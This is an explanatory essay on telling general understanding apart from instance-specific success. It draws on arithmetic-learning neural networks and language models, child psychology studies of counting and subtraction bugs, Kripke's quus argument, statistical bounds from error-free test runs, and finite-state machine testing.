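# How to test whether a system understands a problem in general or only handles particular instances

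## What is the difference between solving instances and understanding a problem in general?

Solving an instance of a problem means giving the right answer to one question, such as 36 + 59. Understanding the problem in general is usually taken to mean having a way to answer every question of that kind. Teachers, psychologists and AI researchers who test for general understanding can ask only a limited number of questions, but they want to draw a conclusion about all the rest.

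Suppose a child and a machine each do twenty additions and get all of them right. Most adults would say that the child can add. A teacher who doubted it could ask how the child got 95 from 36 + 59, and the answer "six and nine make fifteen, write five, carry one" would usually settle the question. It is less clear what would settle it for the machine, which may have stored the twenty answers or may use a procedure that fails on larger numbers. Even a perfect explanation of carrying might not be enough, because the machine could be repeating a textbook rather than describing how it reached its answers. What would show that either of them can add any two numbers?

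### Terms

A problem class is all the questions of one kind, such as every addition of two whole numbers, and an instance is one question from the class. A general method is a procedure that gives the right answer for every instance. For addition, schools teach column addition. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as lining up the two numbers, summing the columns from right to left, and carrying a one to the next column whenever a sum exceeds 9.

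A shortcut gives right answers on some instances for reasons that do not hold for the whole class. For example, adding each column and ignoring the carries gives the right answer for 36 + 51, but for 36 + 59 it gives 85 instead of 95.

A black-box test uses only a system's inputs and outputs. School exams are black-box tests, as are most of the benchmarks on which AI developers report scores. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that a system's success on a finite set of examples, even ones unlike those it learned from, does not by itself establish that it has acquired the rule for further cases.

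A test records performance, the answers given on one occasion, while the tester usually cares about competence, the underlying ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with two failures. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb, whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, point out that a subject can also score well on many tests without the ability the test is meant to measure, for instance by exploiting a pattern the designers never intended.

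### Three adders

Three imaginary machines make the problem concrete.

The table adder stores the sums of all ten thousand pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and looks up each answer. It has no answer if either number is outside that range.

The short-carry adder works column by column and is right except when a carry must pass through five or more columns in a row. A carry passes through a column when the two digits there sum to exactly 9, because the incoming 1 raises the sum to 10 and produces another carry. In 1,555,555 + 1,444,445, the units produce a carry and the next five columns all sum to 9. The correct answer is 3,000,000, but the short-carry adder loses the carry at the fifth of those columns and writes 2,000,000.

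The full-carry adder follows the whole method, however far a carry has to travel.

The three machines give identical answers on two-digit numbers, so even testing all ten thousand pairs would not distinguish them. The short-carry adder is right on every pair of numbers with up to five digits, because they have too few columns for a run of carries long enough to make it fail. Such a run is rare even in random pairs of 20-digit numbers. A given column starts a carry with probability 0.45, each of the next five columns passes it on with probability 0.1, and the run can begin in fifteen places, so the adder fails on about 15 × 0.45 × 0.1^5 of pairs, or one in 15,000.

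Size does rule out the table adder. There are 10^20 whole numbers of at most 20 digits, so there are 10^40 pairs of them. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would need 10^31 seconds to fill the table, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Storing 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 as one entry would only halve the work. A real system that reliably adds 20-digit numbers is therefore not a pure table. It may still be a short-carry adder, because that machine's rules fit on a page.

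The full-carry adder also fits on a page and contains a small table. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) lists 242 cases for column addition (11 × 11 × 2), because each of the two cells holds a digit or a blank, and the carry is either present or absent. These cases cover numbers of any length because the method reuses them in every column.

*Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this difference with a parable about people who add by instinct and don't know how they do it. Their pocket calculators hold sums that experts have typed in for numbers from zero to one hundred, and show "Error: Outrange" for two hundred plus two hundred. Commentators suggest entering more facts, letting the machine collect them from the web, or waiting for more computing power, but nobody looks for the rule. Yudkowsky notes that real processors can add large numbers because they treat a number as an ordered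 structure of smaller parts rather than as an opaque name.

### Neural networks and language models

One character in the parable proposes training a neural network to do arithmetic without its makers learning how. Yudkowsky presents this as another way to avoid understanding arithmetic. The approach has since worked, so whether a system can add in general or only handles particular sums is now a practical question.

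A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The input is a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. Training usually starts from random weights. A computer compares the network's output with the right answer for some examples, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. People can therefore train a network on addition without writing down a method for adding.

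A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, which it handles in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model produces tokens one at a time, drawing each from a distribution of plausible continuations. Arithmetic is convenient for testing because a sum has only one acceptable answer, whereas a translation or summary has many.

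Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights exactly, but none of them corresponds to an instruction. A programmer's adding routine has a line that handles the carry, whereas a network has millions or billions of numbers, and what each one contributes depends on the others and on the input. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It had a single layer and did nothing except add, yet they needed a series of experiments to work out its method and left part of it unexplained.

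The network was a short-carry adder like the imaginary one, but it could reliably carry through fewer columns. It had trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. It handled 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column, but was unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found something similar in three general-purpose language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. A language model writes the leftmost digit of a sum first, before any of the columns from which a carry might come. The behaviour of these models fitted a rule that checks only one column ahead. This is enough for 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 is 13 and there will be a carry whatever the units are. It is not enough for 147 + 255, because 4 + 5 is 9 and the carry depends on the units. The models often got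 sums of this second kind wrong. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a system with this rule, guessing in the doubtful cases, would get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time. That figure treats all nineteen possible column sums as equally likely, but one random pair of digits in ten sums to 9, so 95 per cent is a better estimate. Without a worked example in the prompt, Mistral-7B scored 94.6 per cent and Gemma-7B scored 97.1, so the estimate is close for Mistral and somewhat low for Gemma. The errors are better evidence for the rule, because they fell mostly on sums whose middle digits add up to 9.

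Better training can repair the fault. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained slightly deeper networks on extra examples of long carries, and 29 of their 46 networks then made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. Memorization cannot explain this result, since five-digit addition alone has 10 billion questions and the networks had about 10 million weights. But the error count alone would not rule out the imaginary short-carry adder, because that adder gets only four or five in a million random six-digit pairs wrong.

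A general method for addition need not be the one taught in school. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), networks learned the leftmost digit of a sum first and the units digit last, the reverse of the order expected of a child. Quirke and colleagues derived a procedure from their accurate networks that works from left to right, marks a column "uncertain" when its digits sum to 9, and is exact for numbers of any length. An unusual way of reaching the answer is therefore not evidence that a system lacks a general method.

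The largest models have improved quickly. Most of those that Bie and colleagues tested, which dated from 2025 or earlier, made some errors on sums of only 20 digits. In Mohsenvand's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of 220 problems, which included sums of up to 1,000 digits. Its three errors were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, and the wrong answers had the same form as the right ones. A table of stored answers could not produce these results, but the score alone is not enough to tell whether the three errors were slips in a general method or came from a shortcut that fails on some long sums.

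### Two accounts of understanding

So far "understanding" has meant little more than having a general method. Two working accounts define it more precisely, and they lead to different tests.

*About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) gives a broad account, defining a system's understanding of something as the accuracy of its internal models of that thing. Accuracy here means how many of the relevant parts the models cover, and how correctly they represent those parts and the relations between them. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and four abilities give evidence of it. Prediction is the weakest evidence, because a system can often predict from correlation alone. Achieving goals is stronger evidence, because it requires knowing which change brings about which result. Explanation is stronger still, because a system may reach its goals through what the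 paper calls "hacks", without a proper causal model. The paper ranks re-creation highest, meaning the ability to produce a model detailed enough to replicate the thing's essential features. It recommends testing all four abilities, because leaving any out risks finding understanding where there is none or missing it where it exists.

In *Evaluating Understanding*, Bieger and Thórisson turn the abilities into tests, using the example of an adder, a small electronic circuit that sums three binary digits, with delays built in. A prediction question gives the state of some points in the circuit and asks for the state of others at a given time. A goal question might ask the system to switch an output on before the tenth time step while controlling only two of the three inputs. An explanation question might ask why an AND gate, which is on only when both its inputs are on, has switched on. If one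 input was on all along and the other has just come on, a good explanation picks out the later one. A re-creation task is to build an OR gate, which is on when at least one input is on, from an AND gate and three NOT gates. For ordinary sums, the matching tests would be to answer 36 + 59, find the number that must be added to 36 to get 95, explain why the tens digit of 95 is 9 and not 8, and write a procedure for someone who has never added.

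*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the narrow account. It defines an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every relevant string of text valid or invalid. Exactly one interpretation is correct, and understanding the concept means having that one. For addition, the correct interpretation accepts "36 + 59 = 95", rejects "36 + 59 = 85", and labels every other possible equation correctly. A single real disagreement with the correct interpretation is enough to show that understanding is absent. Showing that it is present would require checking every string, which is not feasible, so examiners of people use small sets of questions that, among people, only those who understand the concept answer correctly. The paper calls these keystone sets.

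On the broad account, the short-carry adder may understand a good deal about addition, since its model of the process is right in every respect except one, whereas on the narrow account it does not understand addition at all. The narrow account is the better choice when the worry is a rare but serious failure. It has to be applied to competence, though, because applying it to raw performance would deny understanding to everyone who has ever slipped in a long sum. The narrow account also ignores how a system gets its answers, so a complete table for some finite class of questions would pass. Many people find this hard to accept, and the philosopher Ned Block pressed the point with an imagined machine that converses by lookup. The broad account gives more credit for explaining and re-creating, but its verdict is a matter of degree and depends on which tasks the tester picks.

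Four kinds of evidence can help show which adder a system resembles. A tester can try new instances on which a table or a shortcut would fail. A tester can also ask the system for the general rule and compare its answer with the correct rule and with what the system does. Both of these are black-box tests. Third, a tester can inspect the mechanism by tracing how the system produces an answer. Fourth, a tester can have the system write its method as a program, or write a proof that the method always works, which other people and machines can check without relying on the system.

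## How do we find out whether a child has grasped a general method?

Teachers and psychologists can't observe a child's method of adding directly, so they set problems, ask for explanations, and compare the explanations with the answers. This usually works, but researchers have found children who passed their tests with wrong rules, and others who used a method before they could describe it.

### The clinical interview

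The best-known way of questioning children is the clinical interview, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget borrowed from psychiatry. The interviewer lets the child talk, guesses what the child thinks, and chooses the next question to test that guess. In *The Child's Conception of the World*, Piaget (1929) explains why he preferred this method to two simpler ones. A fixed list of questions can suggest ideas to a child. A child asked "What makes the sun move?" may answer that God or the wind does it, even if the child had always imagined that the sun moves by itself. Watching children without questioning them avoids this problem, but children leave many of their beliefs unspoken, and an observer often can't tell a belief from a game.

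The interviewer also has to judge what kind of answer the child is giving. Piaget distinguished five kinds: a child may answer at random, make up a story for fun, repeat what the question suggested, work out an answer on the spot, or give one already formed. He most valued answers the child had already formed, but he argued that those worked out on the spot are informative too. In one experiment he dropped a stone into a half-full glass of water and asked why the water rose. All the children under nine said it rose because the stone was heavy, and further questions showed that they were considering the stone's weight and not its size. They would hardly have agreed so well by guessing.

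An interviewer can test a child's answer with a counter-suggestion, which means proposing a contrary view and seeing whether the child gives way. Piaget found that children tend to give up an answer that the question suggested to them, but defend a made-up story even more firmly when challenged. To detect made-up stories, he compared the answers of many children of different ages, since children are unlikely to invent the same story independently. He thought an interviewer needed at least a year of daily practice to do this well.

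Piaget later thought that these interviews relied too much on language. Ginsburg and Opper (1988), in *The Years 2 through 11*, describe how he began to give children objects to handle and to make counter-suggestions regularly. In one task he laid out six sweets in a row and told a boy of 4 years and 7 months to take as many for himself. The boy put about ten sweets close together, added more until his row was as long as the original row, and said the two were the same. A boy of 5 years and 7 months at first matched the six sweets one for one. But when the interviewer pushed one row together, the boy said the longer row had more. A moment later he said the shorter row had more, because it was "a little bundle".

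An older child who did the task with pennies said the numbers were still equal after the interviewer moved them, "Because you've put them closer together". This reason is better evidence than the answer "the same" alone, because it explains the difference in appearance and would apply to any number of pennies.

Piaget's experiments with liquids show why a single right answer is not enough to establish that a child understands a general principle. According to UEFAP's *The Concept of Number*, children of about five and a half to six might say that the amount of liquid stayed the same when an adult poured it into two smaller glasses, but that it increased when the adult used three. An examiner who stopped at two glasses would have wrongly concluded that these children understood that pouring never changes the amount.

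The interview can also make children look less capable than they are. JoVE, a publisher of filmed scientific demonstrations, describes a comparison of two versions of the task with rows of objects. When an adult moved the objects on purpose, as Piaget had done, 12 per cent of the children answered correctly, compared with 62 per cent when the movement looked accidental. A child may take an adult's deliberate action as a hint that something important has changed.

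Counter-suggestions have a similar weakness. *Childrens understanding of the idea of logical necessity*, a study of 80 children aged five to seven, compared two kinds of counter-suggestion, one from an imaginary child who gave a reason and one from an apparently knowledgeable adult who gave none. The children were less likely to reject the adult's. Some children who give way may therefore be deferring to the adult rather than revealing a gap in their understanding. Ginsburg and Opper report that most psychologists outside Geneva, Piaget's city, avoid the method in research because it is not standardized enough. Ginsburg and Opper consider this a mistake because there are good reasons for the method's flexibility.

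### Right answers from wrong rules

Geometry lessons can show the difference between a memorized procedure and a general method. The psychologist Max Wertheimer used the area of a parallelogram as an example in his book *Productive Thinking*. Michael Wertheimer (1996), in *A Contemporary Perspective on the Psychology of Productive Thinking*, explains that the book contrasts reproducing something from memory with seeing how the parts of a problem fit together, and counts school drill among the obstacles to such insight.

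The usual lesson turns the parallelogram into a rectangle. Suppose the figure has sides of 10 and 5 centimetres, rests on a long side, and is 4 centimetres high. A vertical line from one upper corner cuts off a right-angled triangle at that end. Moving the triangle to the other end makes a rectangle of 10 by 4, so the area is 40 square centimetres.

A teacher can then turn the same parallelogram so that it rests on a short side. It is now 8 centimetres high and leans so far that a vertical line from either upper corner misses the base. A pupil who has only memorized the picture from the lesson won't find a triangle to cut off, but one who sees that the cut works because it moves area without changing it can turn the page back, or use the long side as the base wherever it lies. This is a good test because turning the figure changes the features a pupil could have memorized but not the area.

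A pupil can score well for years while using wrong rules. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a twelve-year-old boy whose teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. Since second grade, Benny had followed Individually Prescribed Instruction, a programme in which pupils worked through worksheets alone and needed about 80 per cent on each test to move on. He had completed more units than nearly everyone else in his class.

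When Erlwanger talked to Benny, he found that Benny converted fractions to decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and then placing the decimal point. Benny wrote 2/10 as 1.2 and 5/10 as 1.5. He knew that his rule gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and this did not trouble him.

To calculate with decimals, one boy treated the digits as whole numbers, then gave the answer as many decimal places as there were in the question. This works for multiplication, and he correctly got 0.35 for 0.7 × 0.5. But he also used the rule for addition and got 0.07 instead of 0.7 for 0.3 + 0.4, a mistake that a page of multiplication problems would not have revealed.

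The way Benny passed the tests made his misunderstandings worse. An aide marked his answers against a key and returned them to him. If he had scored too low, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. The key also accepted only one form of each answer, so he could lose a mark for writing 2/4 instead of 1/2. He rightly thought this unfair, but he also concluded that his other rejected answers were correct answers in a different form. He believed, for instance, that 1.0 and 2 8/10 were both right for 2 + 0.8, and that the key listed only one of them.

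Erlwanger found that Benny applied his rules consistently, could justify them to his own satisfaction and did not change them under pressure. His case also shows a limit of counter-suggestion, since a child who stands firm probably believes the answer but may still be wrong.

The rules were hard to dislodge. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks to teach Benny about fractions and decimals, and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny now converted 29/10 and 8/100 to decimals correctly, but he still gave 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4. He also accepted 0.7 for 3/10 + 4/10, explaining that there were no decimals in that question. Measuring things did make him doubt his rule. He knew that his height of 157.5 centimetres and his friend's of 145.5 added up to 303.0, but his rule gave 30.30. One boy's case can't establish how common such rules are, but it shows that a pupil can make rapid progress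 through a well-organized series of tests while misunderstanding much of what they cover.

### Bugs in subtraction

Benny's wrong answers contained information that his scores did not. A consistent wrong rule produces particular wrong answers, and an examiner can work backwards from them to the rule. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, built a computer system to do this. They represented a skill such as subtraction as a network of smaller procedures, and the system constructed a model of the faulty procedure, or "bug", behind a student's mistakes to explain why the student went wrong.

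One common example is always taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. In 58 − 32, the child takes 2 from 8 and 3 from 5 and gets 26, which is correct. In 52 − 38, the child again takes 2 from 8, although the 8 is on the bottom, and 3 from 5, and gets 26. The correct answer is 14, which requires borrowing a ten because 2 is smaller than 8.

Another child might borrow the ten but forget to reduce the 5 to a 4, and so write 24 for 52 − 38. This child still gets 58 − 32 right, because that problem needs no borrowing. The correct method and the two bugs all give the same answer to 58 − 32. For 52 − 38 they give 14, 26 and 24 respectively, so the child's answer shows which one the child is likely to be using.

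A teacher who looks only at scores could miss both bugs. When the upper number has the larger tens digit, 55 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits need no borrowing, so a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would get about 55 per cent of random problems right. On a worksheet where four in five questions need no borrowing, the same child would score 80 per cent, which was enough to pass in Benny's programme.

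Later versions of the system helped show how many bugs there are. Brown and Van Lehn report that their group used its programs to analyse the work of thousands of students and compiled an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. VanLehn calls the variety "surprisingly large" in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*. Friend and Burton listed 110 basic subtraction errors in 1981, which can combine to make many more.

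The way children learn may help to explain why they adopt so many wrong rules. *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) argues that pupils work out arithmetic procedures from the examples they see, contrary to the common belief that they learn by understanding the teacher's explanation. Subtraction examples without borrowing fit both the correct method and the rule "take the smaller digit from the larger", so a child could adopt the wrong rule without having misheard or forgotten anything.

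### Adding one to any number

Counting is one of the first general methods children meet, and it raises the same difficulty. Many two-year-olds can recite the number words up to five or ten, but Sarnecka and Carey (2008) point out that knowing how to count takes more than this. In their task, which needs no long calculation, the experimenter hides four toy frogs, adds one more, and asks whether there are now five or six. A child who understands how counting relates to quantity should know that one more frog means moving one word along the list.

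A child who answers a question about four frogs correctly may know only a fact about the number four. *Starting small* describes children who could add one to five but not to twenty-five, even though they said twenty-six after twenty-five when counting aloud. At this stage they seem to know separate facts rather than a rule, like the imaginary table adder.

*To infinity and beyond* (Cheung, Rubenson and Barner, 2016) tested whether 100 children aged four to seven could add one to particular numbers throughout their counting range, and whether they knew the general principle that every number has a next one. Children did not have either kind of knowledge until they were about five and a half or six, roughly two years after they had learned to count a set of objects accurately. They could therefore carry out the counting procedure without understanding the principle behind it.

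A child can also accept one part of the general principle without accepting another. Sullivan, Cramer-Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Everything is Infinite*, interviewed 112 children aged four to seven about number, space and time. More children accepted that one can always add another unit than accepted that numbers, space or time never end. An adult would infer the second claim from the first, but some of the children evidently had not, so an interviewer who asked only one of the two questions could misjudge what a child believes.

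A further test uses words that children cannot have memorized. Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?*, asked 86 children aged three to six what comes after numbers such as fifty-seven, then gave them invented words for new decades to continue from. A child can do this by knowing that each decade repeats the words from one to nine, but not by memorizing the English number words alone.

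### When explanation and ability come apart

So far the interviews have mostly revealed children who understood less than their answers suggested. Interviews can also miss a method that a child is already using. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, found a way to detect such a method, using problems with a simple shortcut. In a problem such as 27 + 8 − 8, a child can answer 27 without calculating, because adding and subtracting the same number leaves the 27 unchanged. This shortcut works for every problem of this form.

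*From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes how researchers tested 39 German second graders and continued with the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. The children had one session a week for eight weeks. After each problem, the experimenter asked how the child had solved it. The researchers also recorded the children on video and timed each answer. If a child showed no sign of calculating and answered within four seconds, but reported adding and subtracting the numbers, the researchers classified this as unconscious use of the shortcut.

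Almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported it. The average solution time fell abruptly, from 12 seconds on the three problems before a child's first unconscious use of the shortcut to less than 3 seconds on the problem where the child first used it. An interviewer who relied on the children's explanations would have concluded that they were still calculating.

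*Unconscious Insights*, another account of the experiment, reports that 80 per cent of the children described the shortcut within five problems of first using it unconsciously, so they did not lack the words to describe what they had done. It is harder to rule out that a few children knew what they were doing but said they had calculated because they thought adults expected it. Adults, too, often give mistaken reports of their own reasons.

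A child who could report the shortcut did not necessarily know when to use it. Some of the children had four sessions of only problems that added and subtracted the same number. They discovered the shortcut earlier than children who had a mixture of problems, and they used it more often on new kinds of problem. These included problems that suited the shortcut, such as 27 − 8 + 8, and problems where it did not apply (it would not work for 27 + 8 + 8, for example). An interviewer who hears a child describe the shortcut correctly should therefore also set a problem that looks similar but needs a different method.

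The opposite failure, reciting something without being able to use it, appears in one of Piaget's interviews. Ginsburg and Opper recount how a child of 5 years and 3 months looked at six glasses and six bottles in rows of different lengths and said that the longer row had more. When the interviewer asked the child to count them, the child correctly counted six of each, then repeated that the longer row had more. The child did not connect the count to the question of which row had more. There was a similar gap in the children in *Starting small* who could recite "twenty-five, twenty-six" but could not say what one more than twenty-five makes.

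### Why interviews usually work

Despite these failures, a good teacher can often find out from a short conversation what a child has grasped. One reason is that children's mistakes are regular. If a child wrote a different random number for 52 − 38 every time, the teacher could learn nothing about the child's method from the answers. But a child with a bug makes predictable mistakes, so the teacher can test a diagnosis by checking whether the child gives the answer it predicts.

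Children's mistakes are also few compared with all the ways to get subtraction wrong. A list of 110 basic errors is long for a teacher to learn, but if each question ruled out half of the remaining candidates, seven questions would be enough to single out one error, since seven halvings can distinguish 128 possibilities. Combined errors and careless slips make real diagnosis harder, but the basic reasoning is sound, and learning theory makes it exact. The same reasoning explains how a few well-chosen subtractions can serve as a keystone set for children. A child who gets them right could in theory be using a strange rule that fails elsewhere, but experience suggests that children rarely do.

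The errors are also familiar, because adults were once children and teachers see the same mistakes every year. A teacher who sees a child answer 52 − 38 with 26 may recognize at once the habit of always taking the smaller digit from the larger, and can check by setting 41 − 17. A child with that habit will write 36, one who forgets to reduce the tens will write 34, and one who made a slip the first time will probably write the correct answer, 24. The teacher can then ask how the child did it and see whether the explanation fits the answers.

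Benny's tests lacked this freedom to choose the next question. Every pupil got the same questions regardless of his earlier answers, and nobody followed up an answer of 0.07. Erlwanger could immediately ask Benny how he had decided where to put the decimal point, change the numbers, and set the same sum in fractions.

Someone testing a neural network can adapt the questions in the same way, but has no comparable experience of which mistakes to expect. The addition network that Quirke and Barez studied could carry through one column but not reliably through two. A child who has learned to carry repeats the same step in every column, so a teacher who knew only children's mistakes would have had little reason to check for this failure.

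## What can correct answers prove about cases that were never tried?

Correct answers alone prove nothing about a case that nobody has tried, because some rule always fits every answer so far and fails on the next one. To draw a conclusion, the tester has to assume something more. If the questions are a random sample, the tester can use statistics to put a likely upper limit on how often the system goes wrong on questions of the same sort. If the system must be following one of a known set of rules, a few questions may be enough to show which.

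### Quus

The best-known example of such a rule comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with the sum 68 + 57. Suppose a person who has so far added only numbers below 57 answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in every other case. The person should therefore have answered 5. All the person's earlier answers fit addition and quus equally well.

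A tester who has seen someone answer 36 + 59 correctly can rule out this version, because 59 is above the cut-off. But the sceptic can move the cut-off to a number the person has never tried. There will always be such a number, because nobody does more than a limited number of sums.

Kripke's problem is deeper than the tester's, because his sceptic allows the person perfect knowledge of their own mind and past behaviour, and argues that even this does not settle what they meant by "plus". A general instruction in the person's head would not settle it, because the words of the instruction could have quus-like meanings too. The person's dispositions would not either, because they do not cover numbers too long for a human brain to handle, and they include mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to answer 28 to 19 + 19, but we would still call that answer wrong.

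A tester only has to predict a system's answers, which does not require a theory of meaning, so they can reasonably reject quus as needlessly complicated. The philosopher David Lewis similarly replied to Kripke that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas "quadding" means doing something different. Critics answer that people know what they mean by "plus" without having to infer it from the simplest account of their past answers. That may be a good objection to Lewis, but it does not affect a tester, who has to infer what someone else is doing.

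Simplicity is much less help in ruling out the short-carry adder from the first section, which adds correctly unless a carry must pass through five or more columns. Its rule has no arbitrary clause about large numbers, and a network with few layers may well learn a limited carry more easily than an unlimited one. The single-layer network that could carry reliably through only one column is a real example.

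Even right answers to every possible question would not show which method a system used. Doubling a number and then adding 2 always gives the same result as adding 1 and then doubling. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters trained 100 small networks on this task, then tried to identify each network's method by what it could quickly learn next. A network that doubles first needs only one change to compute 4x + 2, while one that adds first needs only one change to compute 4x + 4. By this measure, 54 networks resembled adding first, 13 resembled doubling first, and 33 fitted neither. Only about 22 of the 100 would have been matched to a method by chance, so the networks did differ in some way. But neither their weights nor their internal activity clearly confirmed which method each one used. This uncertainty doesn't matter if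 the tester only wants to know whether a system has a general method, since both methods are right for every number.

### What random questions show

Suppose a system answers n random questions and gets all of them right. If its error rate is p, each answer is right with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a perfect run is (1 − p)^n. The higher the error rate, the more surprising such a run would be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), an article for surgeons, finds the error rate at which the chance falls to 5 per cent by solving

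(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The article credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it for n above 30. Even for n = 20 it gives 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 14 per cent. The child and the machine that each got twenty additions right could still be wrong on about one sum in seven.

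The article applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The 5 per cent is the chance of a perfect run if the error rate is 3/n. The chance that this particular system has an error rate above 3/n is a different number, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that this background knowledge is especially valuable when no failures have occurred, because different ways of representing ignorance can give conflicting estimates. After 1,000 right answers, for example, a tester who began by treating all error rates as equally likely should expect an error rate of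 about 1 in 1,000. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1 in 2,000.

A faulty system can pass many tests. The short-carry adder fails on only about one in 15,000 random pairs of 20-digit numbers, so it would get all of 1,000 such pairs right about 93 per cent of the time. A tester would need about 44,000 random pairs for a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault, but the single sum 1,555,555 + 1,444,445 reveals it.

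The rule of three holds here. A thousand right answers support the claim that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent, and the adder's actual error rate is far lower. But they provide almost no evidence about which adder the tester has. A tester who began by thinking the short-carry and full-carry adders equally likely should still give the short-carry adder a probability of 48 per cent after 1,000 right answers.

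The bound also holds only for questions from the same test distribution. Suppose an accountant uses the short-carry adder to check that two parts of a budget, in whole dollars, add up to exactly ten million. The units digits will usually sum to 10 and every column to their left will sum to 9, so the carry has to pass through every column. For 3,482,915 + 6,517,085, the adder writes 9,000,000. Its error rate on the test distribution was one in 15,000, but it is wrong on 99 out of 100 of these pairs, the exceptions being those where both parts are whole hundreds.

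Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about school exams. A language model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 per cent on another such sample. But people mostly want to use the model for other tasks, and without a further assumption, the exam score doesn't guarantee anything about how well it will do on those.

### Limiting the possible rules

A tester who knows in advance which rules are possible can sometimes prove that the system has the right one. Suppose the tester knows that the rule is a polynomial, a formula made of powers of a variable, such as 3x^2 + 2x + 1, and that its degree, the highest power in it, is at most d. Then its values at any d + 1 points identify it. If two different polynomials of degree at most d agreed at d + 1 points, their difference would be zero at all of those points, but a nonzero polynomial of degree at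 most d can be zero at no more than d points.

The formula 2x produces the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and gives 12 as the next term. The formula 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5) produces the same five terms but gives 132 as the next, so the five terms alone prove nothing about the sixth. If the tester also knows that the rule is a polynomial of degree at most 4, the second formula is ruled out because its degree is 5, and the five terms prove that the rule is 2x.

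A finite list of possible wrong rules also makes a finite test sufficient. For each wrong rule, the tester finds a question that the rule answers incorrectly, so the test never needs more questions than there are wrong rules. It usually needs far fewer, since one question can rule out several.

Random questions can do the same job less efficiently. If there are N wrong rules and each gives wrong answers to more than a fraction e of questions, the chance that a set of n random questions fails to expose at least one of them is at most N × (1 − e)^n. With about 150 random problems, a teacher could be 95 per cent sure of exposing every error on the list of 110 basic subtraction errors that affects more than one problem in twenty.

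Even when the possible mistakes follow a simple pattern, a finite test may be unable to rule them all out. For example, an endless family of short-carry adders could include one that fails when a carry must pass through five columns, another that fails at six, and so on. Any finite set of sums has a longest carry, and an adder that fails only on longer carries will get every sum right. But if the tester knows that every adder in the family fails at twenty columns or fewer, a single sum with a carry through twenty columns will expose them all.

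### Machines with a known number of states

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for finite-state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states, and its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state. Column addition from right to left needs two states, "carry" and "no carry", with a pair of digits as the input at each step. The short-carry adder needs six, because it must also count how many columns a carry has already passed through, from zero to four.

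In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why a tester must assume something about the machine. If the longest test has N inputs, a machine could behave correctly for the first N inputs and differently from then on, which is the same problem that quus raises for addition. Moore, whose 1956 paper helped found the field, used the example of a combination lock, which gives no sign of opening until someone enters the whole combination.

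A finite set of tests can be enough if the machine's number of states has a known limit. Chow (1978) gave a method for constructing such a set in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, and Vasilevskii found the same method independently. The tester tries every input in every state, then adds every possible sequence of further inputs, up to a length equal to the number of states the machine might have beyond those in the specification. Each test ends with inputs that reveal which state the machine has reached. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), a machine that passes and has no more states than the specification must give the right output for all of the infinitely many possible input sequences.

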